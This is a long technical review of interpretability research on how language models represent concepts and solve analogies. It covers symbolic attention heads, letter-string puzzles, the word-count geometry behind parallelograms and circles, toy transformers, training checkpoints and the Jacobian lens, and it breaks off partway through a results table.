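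They scored each head by how far patching moved the model's preference from the original answer y to the predicted answer y*:

s = (logit of y* − logit of y, after patching) − (logit of y* − logit of y, before patching)

For example, if "ixe" is 2 points behind "ks" before patching and 0.5 points ahead afterwards, the head's score is 2.5. Patching at the last items of the completed lines identified the symbol abstraction heads, and patching at the end of the prompt identified the symbolic induction heads. Keeping the rule the same and swapping "ks" and "ixe" identified the retrieval heads.

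They also checked whether each kind of head gave similar outputs for the same variable or for the same token. These are the correlations with the pattern expected in each case:

| Heads | Layers | Variables | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Late | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads still carry some information about particular tokens, but a linear probe trained to read the variable from their outputs was 98.6 per cent accurate on prompts with entirely new tokens. When Yang and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control tests, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

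Of the 13 models tested, all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, which were bad at the task, showed little evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

### How far the three-stage account holds up

Finding that a head is necessary and that a probe can read something from it doesn't establish what the head does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example in which Qwen2.5 7B had to add and subtract times of day. Restoring one ablated head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Moving activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the effect wasn't specific to addition.

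The symbolic heads do better on this kind of test, because patching them moves the model towards the specific answer expected from a change of rule. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) took the test further with smaller models. Gemma 2 2B was right on 17 per cent of ABA prompts with one example and 99 per cent with ten. Copying the outputs of all three kinds of head from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy to 88 per cent. When Wessel removed the examples and left only two tokens, the same two tokens could lead to either answer, depending on whether the copied activations came from an ABA or an ABB prompt.

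Wessel also copied the symbolic induction heads' outputs between one-example and ten-example prompts that had no tokens in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked as well as copying between prompts with the same tokens. On ABA prompts, it achieved only about two thirds of the effect in Gemma and half in Qwen 3 4B. So the information these heads carry is only partly abstract in those two models.

The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all the heads in Llama 3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.86 with the function vector score, but only 0.11 with the score for ordinary induction heads, which repeat earlier text. When Wessel added a function vector for ABA to Gemma with no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 1 to 86 per cent. Ablating the retrieval heads then reduced accuracy to 13 per cent, because the model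 had been given the rule but couldn't use it. This separates extracting a rule from applying it more clearly than Lee and colleagues could, though for a much simpler relation.

The overlap with function vectors also suggests that Yang and colleagues' variables may depend on the prompt's format, even if they don't depend on specific tokens. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation differ between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because they changed the tokens but kept the format.

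A model can also complete these patterns in another way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the task. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. They kept the last two tokens of the prompt in separate subspaces and rotated these for one rule but not the other, so that the right token was where the output step could read it.

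### The dispute about letter strings

People who debate whether language models really reason by analogy have mostly relied on the models' answers, often to letter-string puzzles. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter designed these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy without requiring much background knowledge. He and Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that solves them. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) gives a typical example: if abc changes to abd, how would you change pqrs in the same way?

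Most people would say pqrt, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Someone who reads the change literally as "replace the last letter with d" would say pqrd. Other puzzles need a more elaborate mapping. The last letter of xyz, for example, has no successor. One elegant answer is wyz, which comes from matching a with z, so that "last letter" becomes "first letter" and "successor" becomes "predecessor".

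In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 equalled or beat typical human performance on most of the analogies they tried, including letter strings, according to *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024). To address the objection that GPT-3 had seen many similar puzzles in training, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, introduced a made-up alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used scrambled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols.

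Lewis and Mitchell's 136 human participants got 75.3 per cent of the answers right. GPT-3 got 48.8 per cent, GPT-3.5 35.0 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). The models did worse even when the alphabet differed only slightly from the usual one.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that these puzzles also test counting, which language models are bad at. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find a letter in the list and count from there. GPT-4 solved scrambled-alphabet puzzles about as well as people when it could run code to count, but did as badly as the critics had reported when it couldn't.

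The reply shows that a wrong answer on these puzzles doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed the analogy. But counting can't be the whole explanation, because with steps of one letter the model only has to find a letter in the list and copy the next one. Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one cell left blank, which involve no new alphabet. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that moving the blank away from the bottom right corner made the task harder for the models but hardly affected people.

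These results are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and many models now routinely write out intermediate steps and run code, which should remove much of the difficulty with counting. Scores on newer tests can also mislead. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone can substantially overstate models' abstract reasoning when puzzles are presented as text, but can understate it when they are presented as images. With images, a model may find the right concept but struggle to apply it.

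### What happens inside a model that solves letter strings

The internal evidence counts against the strongest form of the objection, that models only retrieve something similar from their training data. Symbolic heads work on sequences of random tokens, and in Llama 3.1 8B the information they carry can be moved to a prompt with different tokens without losing its effect. But ABA is about the easiest possible case for a transformer, because attention heads already work by comparing tokens, and the answer is always a token in the prompt.

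Letter strings are harder because the answer can be a letter that doesn't appear in the prompt. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B puzzles in which the last letter moved forward in the alphabet or the first letter moved back. With two examples, it solved 99.2 per cent of the first kind and 82.0 per cent of the second. They found the same three stages, partly in the same heads, and found that MLPs mattered mainly after the retrieval heads had acted. This suggests that to change wxy to wxz, the model first copies y from the prompt and then uses MLPs to turn it into z.

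They found three stages for synonyms and antonyms as well, but the heads were more specialised. Symbolic induction heads that scored high for one relation tended to score low for the other, with a correlation of −0.63. Llama therefore seems to use a similar sequence of steps for different analogies, but not one shared set of heads.

Yang and colleagues used only the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't settle why scrambled ones are difficult, but the same patching tests could help. If the heads pick out the right letter and the right relation, and the MLPs then produce the next letter of the ordinary alphabet, the failure lies in applying the relation, much as Webb, Holyoak and Lu argue. If the symbol abstraction heads never detect that one letter follows another in the new order, the failure comes earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell are right that the ability depends on familiar material.

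## How concepts and analogies form during training

Parallelograms, circles and symbolic heads must form during training, because nobody builds them into a language model. Some of this geometry is already present in counts of which words occur near each other. To study how a network learns to draw analogies, researchers have trained small transformers on invented facts, so that they control all of the training data. A few teams have compared checkpoints saved during the training of real language models.

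### Parallelograms from word counts

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, use a simple model of word counts to explain why the vectors of word2vec and GloVe form parallelograms. They start from the ratio

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. A ratio of 1 means that the two words meet as often as chance predicts.

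In this model, every word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute affects the ratio independently of the others. Suppose the ratio gets a factor of 1.6 if two words agree on being royal or not, and 0.4 if they differ. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty but differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. Taking the natural logarithm of every ratio gives this table:

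| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.73 | −1.14 |
| queen | 0.25 | 0.65 | −1.14 | −0.73 |
| man | −0.73 | −1.14 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| woman | −1.14 | −0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a table like this into a short vector for each word, and the best compression uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplying by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues capture most of the table. Two matter here:

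- (1, 1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 2.77, separates royalty from commoners;
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.81, separates male from female.

For example, multiplying the "king" row by the first list gives 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.73 + 1.14 = 2.77. (A third eigenvector has the same value for every word, so it makes no difference to analogies.)

If we scale each list to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue, every word gets two coordinates. King is at (0.83, 0.45), queen at (0.83, −0.45), man at (−0.83, 0.45) and woman at (−0.83, −0.45). King − man + woman is then (0.83, −0.45), which are queen's coordinates. The same method works for Athens, Greece, Beijing and China, with city or country as one attribute and Greek or Chinese as the other.

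The logarithm matters because it turns the product of the factors into a sum. Without it, the table has another eigenvector, (1, −1, −1, 1), whose entries are the products of the two attributes. On that coordinate, king and woman are at 0.35 and queen and man are at −0.35, so king − man + woman gives 1.04 instead of queen's −0.35. Korchinski and colleagues proved that with the logarithm, the parallelograms are exact for any number of attributes. Vectors built from Wikipedia text also solved more of a standard set of 19,544 analogies when they used logarithms instead of the raw ratios.

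Real vocabularies don't have a word for every combination of attributes. The arithmetic still worked very well in a simulation with 12 attributes that kept only 15 per cent of the possible words and added noise to the counts. The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and its assumption that attributes act independently is surely only roughly true.

### Why deleting the pairs changes so little

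In 2020, Chiang and colleagues found that the arithmetic still works when every sentence containing both words in a pair, such as "king" and "queen", is removed from the training text. The model therefore seems able to learn the relation without seeing the two words together.

According to Korchinski and colleagues, "queen" gets its gender from all the words it occurs with, and "king" is only one of them. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, so the table has 65,536 entries. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting these pairs changes only 256 entries. This can shift the eigenvalues by at most about 16 (the square root of 256), up to a constant factor, while the important eigenvalues are of the order of 256. The deletion matters less as the number of words grows.

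Repeating the deletion on Wikipedia counts reduced accuracy only a little. Each deleted entry in the logarithmic table became zero, the value it would have if the two words appeared together as often as chance predicts. The deletion also adds some weak, noisy eigenvectors, which spoil the arithmetic if the vectors have enough dimensions to include them.

### Circles and hierarchies from the same source

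The same approach explains why months lie on a circle in a model's representations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends mostly on the time between them. For example, April and May occur together about as often as October and November.

The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose each season scores 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

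| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Apart from an eigenvector whose entries are the same for all seasons, the strongest two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with an eigenvalue of 3. Using each season's entries in these two eigenvectors as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. For 12 months, the strongest pair of eigenvectors is a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. Weaker pairs with faster cycles add ripples to the circle.

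Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. For American states, the strongest components vary slowly across the map, which explains why linear probes can recover places' coordinates. Karkada and colleagues derived the curves for months and years mathematically and found they matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations inside a large language model.

The months still formed a circle in the right order after every co-occurrence between two months was removed from the Wikipedia counts. Other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but a set of number words was not.

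If the circle comes from word counts, a model will have it whether or not the model uses it to calculate. That fits the evidence that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition. But word counts don't fully explain the circle in a language model, because a theory of fixed word vectors doesn't cover the model's use of context. "May" is both a month and a verb, and when a prompt made clear which was meant, the months became more circular from layer to layer.

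Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the theory to categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They found that co-occurrence between words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet's hierarchy. They proved that when this pattern holds in a symmetric hierarchy, the eigenvectors separate broad categories before narrow ones. If organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish, the first split is between plants and animals. The next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

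To test this, they sampled thousands of small hierarchies of 15 words from WordNet. In both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of the language model Gemma 2B, the leading eigenvectors matched the predicted ones much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. Their model also reproduced the near-right angles between a category and the step to its subcategory. Park and colleagues had explained these angles as a requirement for changing one concept without changing another.

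Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. The first part of their argument is convincing, since word2vec has the same geometry and makes almost no use of it. The evidence about Gemma is weaker. Gemma's vectors resemble those that word counts would produce, but a transformer could arrive at the same arrangement both because of word counts and because the arrangement is useful.

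### Memorising, composing, then drawing analogies

Word counts can explain how vectors come to form parallelograms, but not how a network learns to use one to answer a question. Minegishi and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, using an invented world of two categories that have the same structure but different members.

Suppose the first category contains A, B and C, and the second contains their counterparts A′, B′ and C′. An arbitrary label gives the relation between each ordered pair in the first category, and the counterparts have the same labels. The transformer trains on three kinds of fact:

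- Atomic facts give one relation, such as "A r₁ B" and "A′ r₁ B′".
- Compositional facts chain two relations. If "A r₁ B" and "B r₂ C" are true, then "A r₁ r₂" leads to C.
- Analogical facts name counterparts, using a special token f, as in "A f A′" and "B f B′".

The researchers held back a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical ones for testing. To complete "C f" with C′, the network must find the member of the second category that has the same relations as C. This is closer to Gentner's idea of analogy than the Athens sentence, because the members share no attributes and the network can match them only by their relations.

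The standard network had one layer, one attention head and activations of 128 numbers. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to compose relations it had not seen together, and only later learned to find unseen counterparts.

Analogy was also far more sensitive to the training conditions:

| Change | Composition | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Only 100 relation labels | Learned | Never learned |
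| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Learned | Learned sooner |
| Weight decay of 1 | Learned | Never learned |
| Activations of 64 numbers | Slower | Almost never learned |
| Activations of 512 numbers | Faster | Harder to learn than with 128 or 256 |
| Many atomic facts removed | Learned | Never learned |

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each training step, which discourages memorising. A moderate amount helped here, but the highest setting failed, which suggests that small weights alone don't produce analogies. The widest network also did badly, but its learning rate may be the cause, since deeper networks did badly at first and recovered when the researchers changed the learning rate.

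The effect of the relation labels shows how artificial this world is. By default there were 20 entities, ten in each category, and 10,000 labels. Ten entities form only 90 ordered pairs, so almost every pair shared its label only with its counterpart in the other category, and the label alone nearly identified the match. With 100 labels, more than half the pairs share their label with another pair in the same category. Natural relations are more like this, since "capital of" holds for nearly 200 pairs. The default test was also tiny, since it used a tenth of ten analogical facts, or one fact per run. However, the researchers averaged over three runs and found the same ability in larger worlds of 100 entities.

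They also relaxed some of the other assumptions. Changing some labels in the second category made the match imperfect and steadily reduced accuracy. Without the token f, the network could still learn to complete a matching group of entities, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

### Measuring alignment

The researchers measured how close counterparts were with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between their embeddings:

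E = Σ ‖h(X) − h(X′)‖²

The sum here counts each pair of counterparts once, whereas the researchers' formula can count each pair twice, which doubles the total. The energy fell sharply during training, before the network could solve new analogies.

They also measured parallelism, the cosine between the step from an entity to its counterpart and the vector for f:

parallelism = cos(h(X′) − h(X), h(f))

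The unembedding vector was used for X′ because it determines the network's answer. Parallelism rose together with accuracy, and the attention from f to the source entity rose somewhat earlier. The network therefore seems to copy C to the position of f and add the two vectors, so that C + f is close to C′. This is the parallelogram rule again, but here the network does the addition itself.

Low energy alone doesn't show that the rule will work. Suppose A is at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), and f is (0, 1):

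| Arrangement | A′ | B′ | Energy | Parallelism for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel steps | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Opposite steps | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 and −1 |
| Long parallel steps | (0, 10) | (2, 10) | 200 | 1 and 1 |

The first two arrangements have the same energy, but in the second, no single vector takes both A to A′ and B to B′. The third has a hundred times the energy of the first, although its steps are parallel. The energy can also reach zero if all the embeddings collapse to one point, which makes A′ and B′ indistinguishable to the network. Making every vector in the first arrangement ten times shorter cuts the energy from 2 to 0.02 without changing the arrangement's shape.

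In some runs with 1,000 relation labels, the network learned to draw analogies and then gradually lost the ability, although its training data had not changed. The energy rose at the same time, and the researchers suggest that fitting the training facts too closely destroyed the alignment. But they found that embeddings can keep growing after learning has levelled off, which raises the energy even when accuracy is stable. Parallelism is therefore a better test of lost alignment, because it is measured by a cosine, which doesn't depend on vector length.

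### A similar pattern across the layers of Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real language models, using a prompt that described entities and the relations between them. Entity 1 has relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3. Entity 6 has relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. The prompt then asked which entity corresponds to 3 if 1 corresponds to 6. Gemma 2 2B gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 74 per cent.

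The researchers then followed the activations from layer to layer. In the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the energy between counterparts fell in the later layers as the probability the logit lens gave the right answer rose. When the prompt contained more entities, the answer appeared in later layers. The same pattern held in Llama models and on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

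The likeness to the toy network is suggestive, but the fall there happened over training steps rather than layers. The 2-billion-parameter model's success also depended on notation. When the researchers removed the markers around the entity numbers, the probability of the right answer dropped to 9 per cent. Activations might also move closer together in late layers for reasons unrelated to analogy, in which case pairs that don't correspond would move together as well.

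Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational. They suggest patching activations or editing the geometry directly to test whether the alignment produces the answer.

### Why the order of learning can matter

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved that alignment can arise in an even simpler case. A model learns that chairs are used for resting, that sofas are used for resting, and that sofas are furniture, and the question is whether it will infer that chairs are furniture. Xu et al. call the first two facts similarity premises and the third an attribution premise. In Gentner's terms, this is closer to literal similarity than to analogy, because chairs and sofas share a property rather than a system of relations.

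The network has one attention layer followed by a linear layer. The attention layer's value matrix V turns the embedding of "chair" or "sofa" into an internal vector. Training the network to answer "used for resting" for both words pushes their vectors towards the direction that produces this answer, so they end up nearly the same. When the linear layer then learns to answer "furniture" for the sofa's vector, it gives the same answer for the chair's.

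They compared three ways of ordering the facts:

1. With all the facts together, the chair and sofa vectors align, and the network gets every new inference right. The proof requires the similarity premises to occur more often than the attribution premise.
2. With the similarity premises first and the attribution premise afterwards, the result is the same.
3. If the network first learns that chairs are for resting and sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are for resting, it learns every fact but does no better than chance on the inference.

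The first case needs the extra repetition because training moves the sofa's vector in two directions. Roughly, if the similarity premises occur κ times as often as the attribution premise, the chair's vector is (κ, 0) and the sofa's is (κ, 1). Their cosine is κ / √(κ² + 1), which is 0.71 for κ = 1 and 0.95 for κ = 3. In Xu and colleagues' one-layer experiments, the cosine was 0.92 for κ = 3. In practice, the inference also worked at κ = 1, which their proof doesn't cover.

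The third case fails partly because of how Xu and colleagues set up the proof. In the first phase, the chair and the sofa have no answer in common, so nothing aligns them. In the second phase, the network can't change V, so learning the new fact can't align them either. Real training doesn't freeze the early layers. But when they trained GPT-2 on the invented facts without freezing anything, it still got only 0.7 per cent of the inferences right in the third case, compared with 100 per cent in the other two.

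They also fine-tuned pretrained models on facts in ordinary English. These are the percentages of correct inferences:

| Order | Llama 3, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 73 | 85 | 84 |
| Attribution last | 86 | 72 | 75 |
| Similarity last | 53 | 33 | 34 |

The order still matters, but far less than in the toy network, which succeeds or fails completely depending on the order. The models may have learned some of the correct answers beforehand, since the facts were true and common. Earlier learning can't explain the difference between the rows, because each model started with the same knowledge in all three cases.

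Xu and colleagues then applied the theory to chains of two facts, where a model learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and has to infer that A leads to C. In their setting, the model can do this only if the training data also contain facts of the form "B is B", which align A with B. GPT-2 succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time when trained with these facts and never without them.

In the toy world of two categories, by contrast, the network learned composition easily and before analogy. Minegishi and colleagues trained that network on most of the compositional facts, while Xu and colleagues' training data contained no chains at all. Which ability comes first therefore depends on the training data, and there is no good reason to expect the same order in every language model.

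### Features in real training checkpoints

Published checkpoints let researchers find out when a model's concepts form. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would produce feature lists that are hard to compare. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list of features for several checkpoints, with separate weights for reading and rebuilding each checkpoint's activations. Researchers had already used crosscoders to compare models before and after their training as assistants.

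*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance, about 50 per cent, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the model's activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

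To see when each feature mattered, the researchers estimated at each checkpoint how much removing it would change the model's preference for the right verb. They then divided each of the feature's effects by its total across all checkpoints. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, its scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

After 1 billion tokens of training, many of the important features in Pythia detected pieces of words, such as "-ans" or "-ists". By 4 billion, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". A feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions", mattered mostly at the end of training, after 286 billion tokens. But a feature for "man" scored 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion, so either the model stopped using it for a while or the estimates are noisy.

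In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around one particular point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. They describe two phases, statistical learning followed by feature learning, which fits the idea that models first pick up simple word statistics and then build on them. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) compared SAEs across checkpoints and model sizes, and likewise found clear thresholds at which features for particular subjects emerge.

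These studies support the idea that models generally learn simple features before more abstract ones. But they tracked grammar and subject matter, not analogies, so they don't show whether real models learn to compose relations before they draw analogies. Researchers could check this by testing the published checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo on both kinds of problem.

### How often a model must see a fact

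Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* using linear operators like those of Hernandez and colleagues, which map a subject such as France to an object such as Paris. For eight checkpoints of each of two OLMo models, they counted how often the subjects and objects of about two dozen relations had appeared together in the training data up to that checkpoint. They then measured how often an operator could change the model's answer from one object to another.

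This success rate correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred. It was usually above 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation had occurred together a certain number of times on average. This threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It didn't depend on how far training had progressed, so a frequent relation could become linear very early.

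The link was strong enough for Merullo and colleagues to estimate how often particular objects occurred in GPT-J's training data, using a formula fitted to OLMo. Their estimates were correct to within a factor of ten in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent when they used only the model's probabilities and accuracy.

OLMo 7B evidently knew many facts about stars without storing them in a form that one linear operator could capture. When given examples, the model could name a star's constellation 84 per cent of the time, but the operator succeeded in only 44 per cent of cases. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

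The study didn't change the training data, so it can't show that frequency causes linearity. Frequent relations may also be simpler or involve better-known things. The result also seems hard to reconcile with the deletion experiments, in which the parallelogram for a relation remained even though its pairs never occurred together. Frequent co-occurrence may mainly be a sign that the training data contains a lot about both things, in which case other words could supply the same information. Alternatively, fixed word vectors may need only similar contexts, while a transformer that has to answer "Paris" may need training text that states the fact itself. Training two otherwise identical language models, one without any passage that mentions both a country and its capital, would help decide between these explanations.

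## Reading the unspoken concepts in the middle of a computation

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has an unspoken intermediate step, like the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. A probe could detect "spider" in the activations, but only if researchers had thought to look for it.

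The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, scores every token in the vocabulary at once. Shone and Dunlap used it to read what neurons add. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and number a model's layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way through.

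### From an activation to a list of words

The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. To build it, researchers compute how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final vector at that position and every later one. This gives a set of Jacobians, which they average over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

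J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling (norm) and the unembedding W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) points out that the relation operators of Hernandez and colleagues use the same approximation, but each operator covers one relation and includes a constant term that the lens omits.

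Averaging across texts separates a concept from what the model is doing with it in a particular text. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in each of four texts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score for "eight" by 0.8, but it has no effect on "eight" in the other three. The average increases are 0.4 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the lens reads the direction as "spider", even though the score for "eight" rose more than the score for "spider" in the question about legs.

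Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. A third method, the tuned lens, also uses a linear map for each layer, but the map is trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on a prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken step "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but produced only meaningless fragments before layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly missed "Mars".

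Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, explains that the tuned lens skips ahead because a regression captures everything that tends to follow from an activation, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation (*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, 2026). However, the average Jacobian and the regression would be the same matrix if activations followed a normal distribution and the output depended only on them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this link to analyse how the Jacobian lens departs from the best linear readout when activations aren't normally distributed.

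Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of the steps than either alternative. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions, which need two facts, but large on arithmetic, rhymes and multilingual prompts. In an independent comparison on the middle-to-late layers of Minerva-7B, the J-lens detected 25 cases in which the model suppressed a word it had represented, and the logit lens detected 21 of them (*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, 2026). In early layers, each lens found cases that the other missed, which looks more like noise than an advantage for either.

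### J-space, and how to swap one concept for another

Each token has a J-lens vector, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these vectors can produce any point in the activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the points that can be written as a sum of only a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

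In a two-dimensional space with three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), J-space consists of three rays from the origin if only one vector can be used at a time. The activation (2, 1) lies on none of these rays. Its J-space part is the nearest point on any of them, (2, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). The J-space part makes up 80 per cent of the activation's squared length in this example. In Sonnet 4.5, it explains at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, beyond what random vectors would explain.

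To test whether the model uses a concept, the researchers exchange it for another. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V, work out how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h (where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), and swap the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 2). The activation is 3 times "spider" plus 0.5 times "ant", plus a remainder of (0, 0, 2) that belongs to neither. Swapping the two coefficients gives 0.5 times "spider" plus 3 times "ant" plus the same remainder, or (2.3, 2.4, 2). The pseudoinverse is needed to find the coefficients because the two vectors overlap. The dot product of the original activation with "ant" is 2.3 rather than 0.5, and 1.8 of that comes from "spider".

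### Swapping spider for ant

On the question about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant" at every position, Sonnet's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 per cent.

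The same procedure worked on other kinds of hidden step. When Sonnet was given the line "The soldier marched into the night", it continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In another test, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, and the lens showed the English word "big". Swapping "big" for "long" made the model answer "long" in Chinese. This fits the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares antonym features across languages.

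These results may have a simpler explanation, which Nanda illustrates with a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus an offset for capitals, as in word analogies. The model could then pick up Frenchness from "champagne", add "capital", and arrive at Paris without first identifying the country. Swapping France for China would still change the answer, because it would also shift the activation from Paris towards Beijing.

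If the simpler explanation were right, swapping the answers directly should work at the same depth as swapping the intermediate concepts. In Sonnet, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which is good evidence that it works in two steps. But when Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the simpler explanation remains possible for Qwen. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris.

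Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They made a probe for each intermediate concept from the average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split the probe into its J-space part, which typically had only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder, and then swapped concepts along each part in 90 two-hop questions:

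| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60 |
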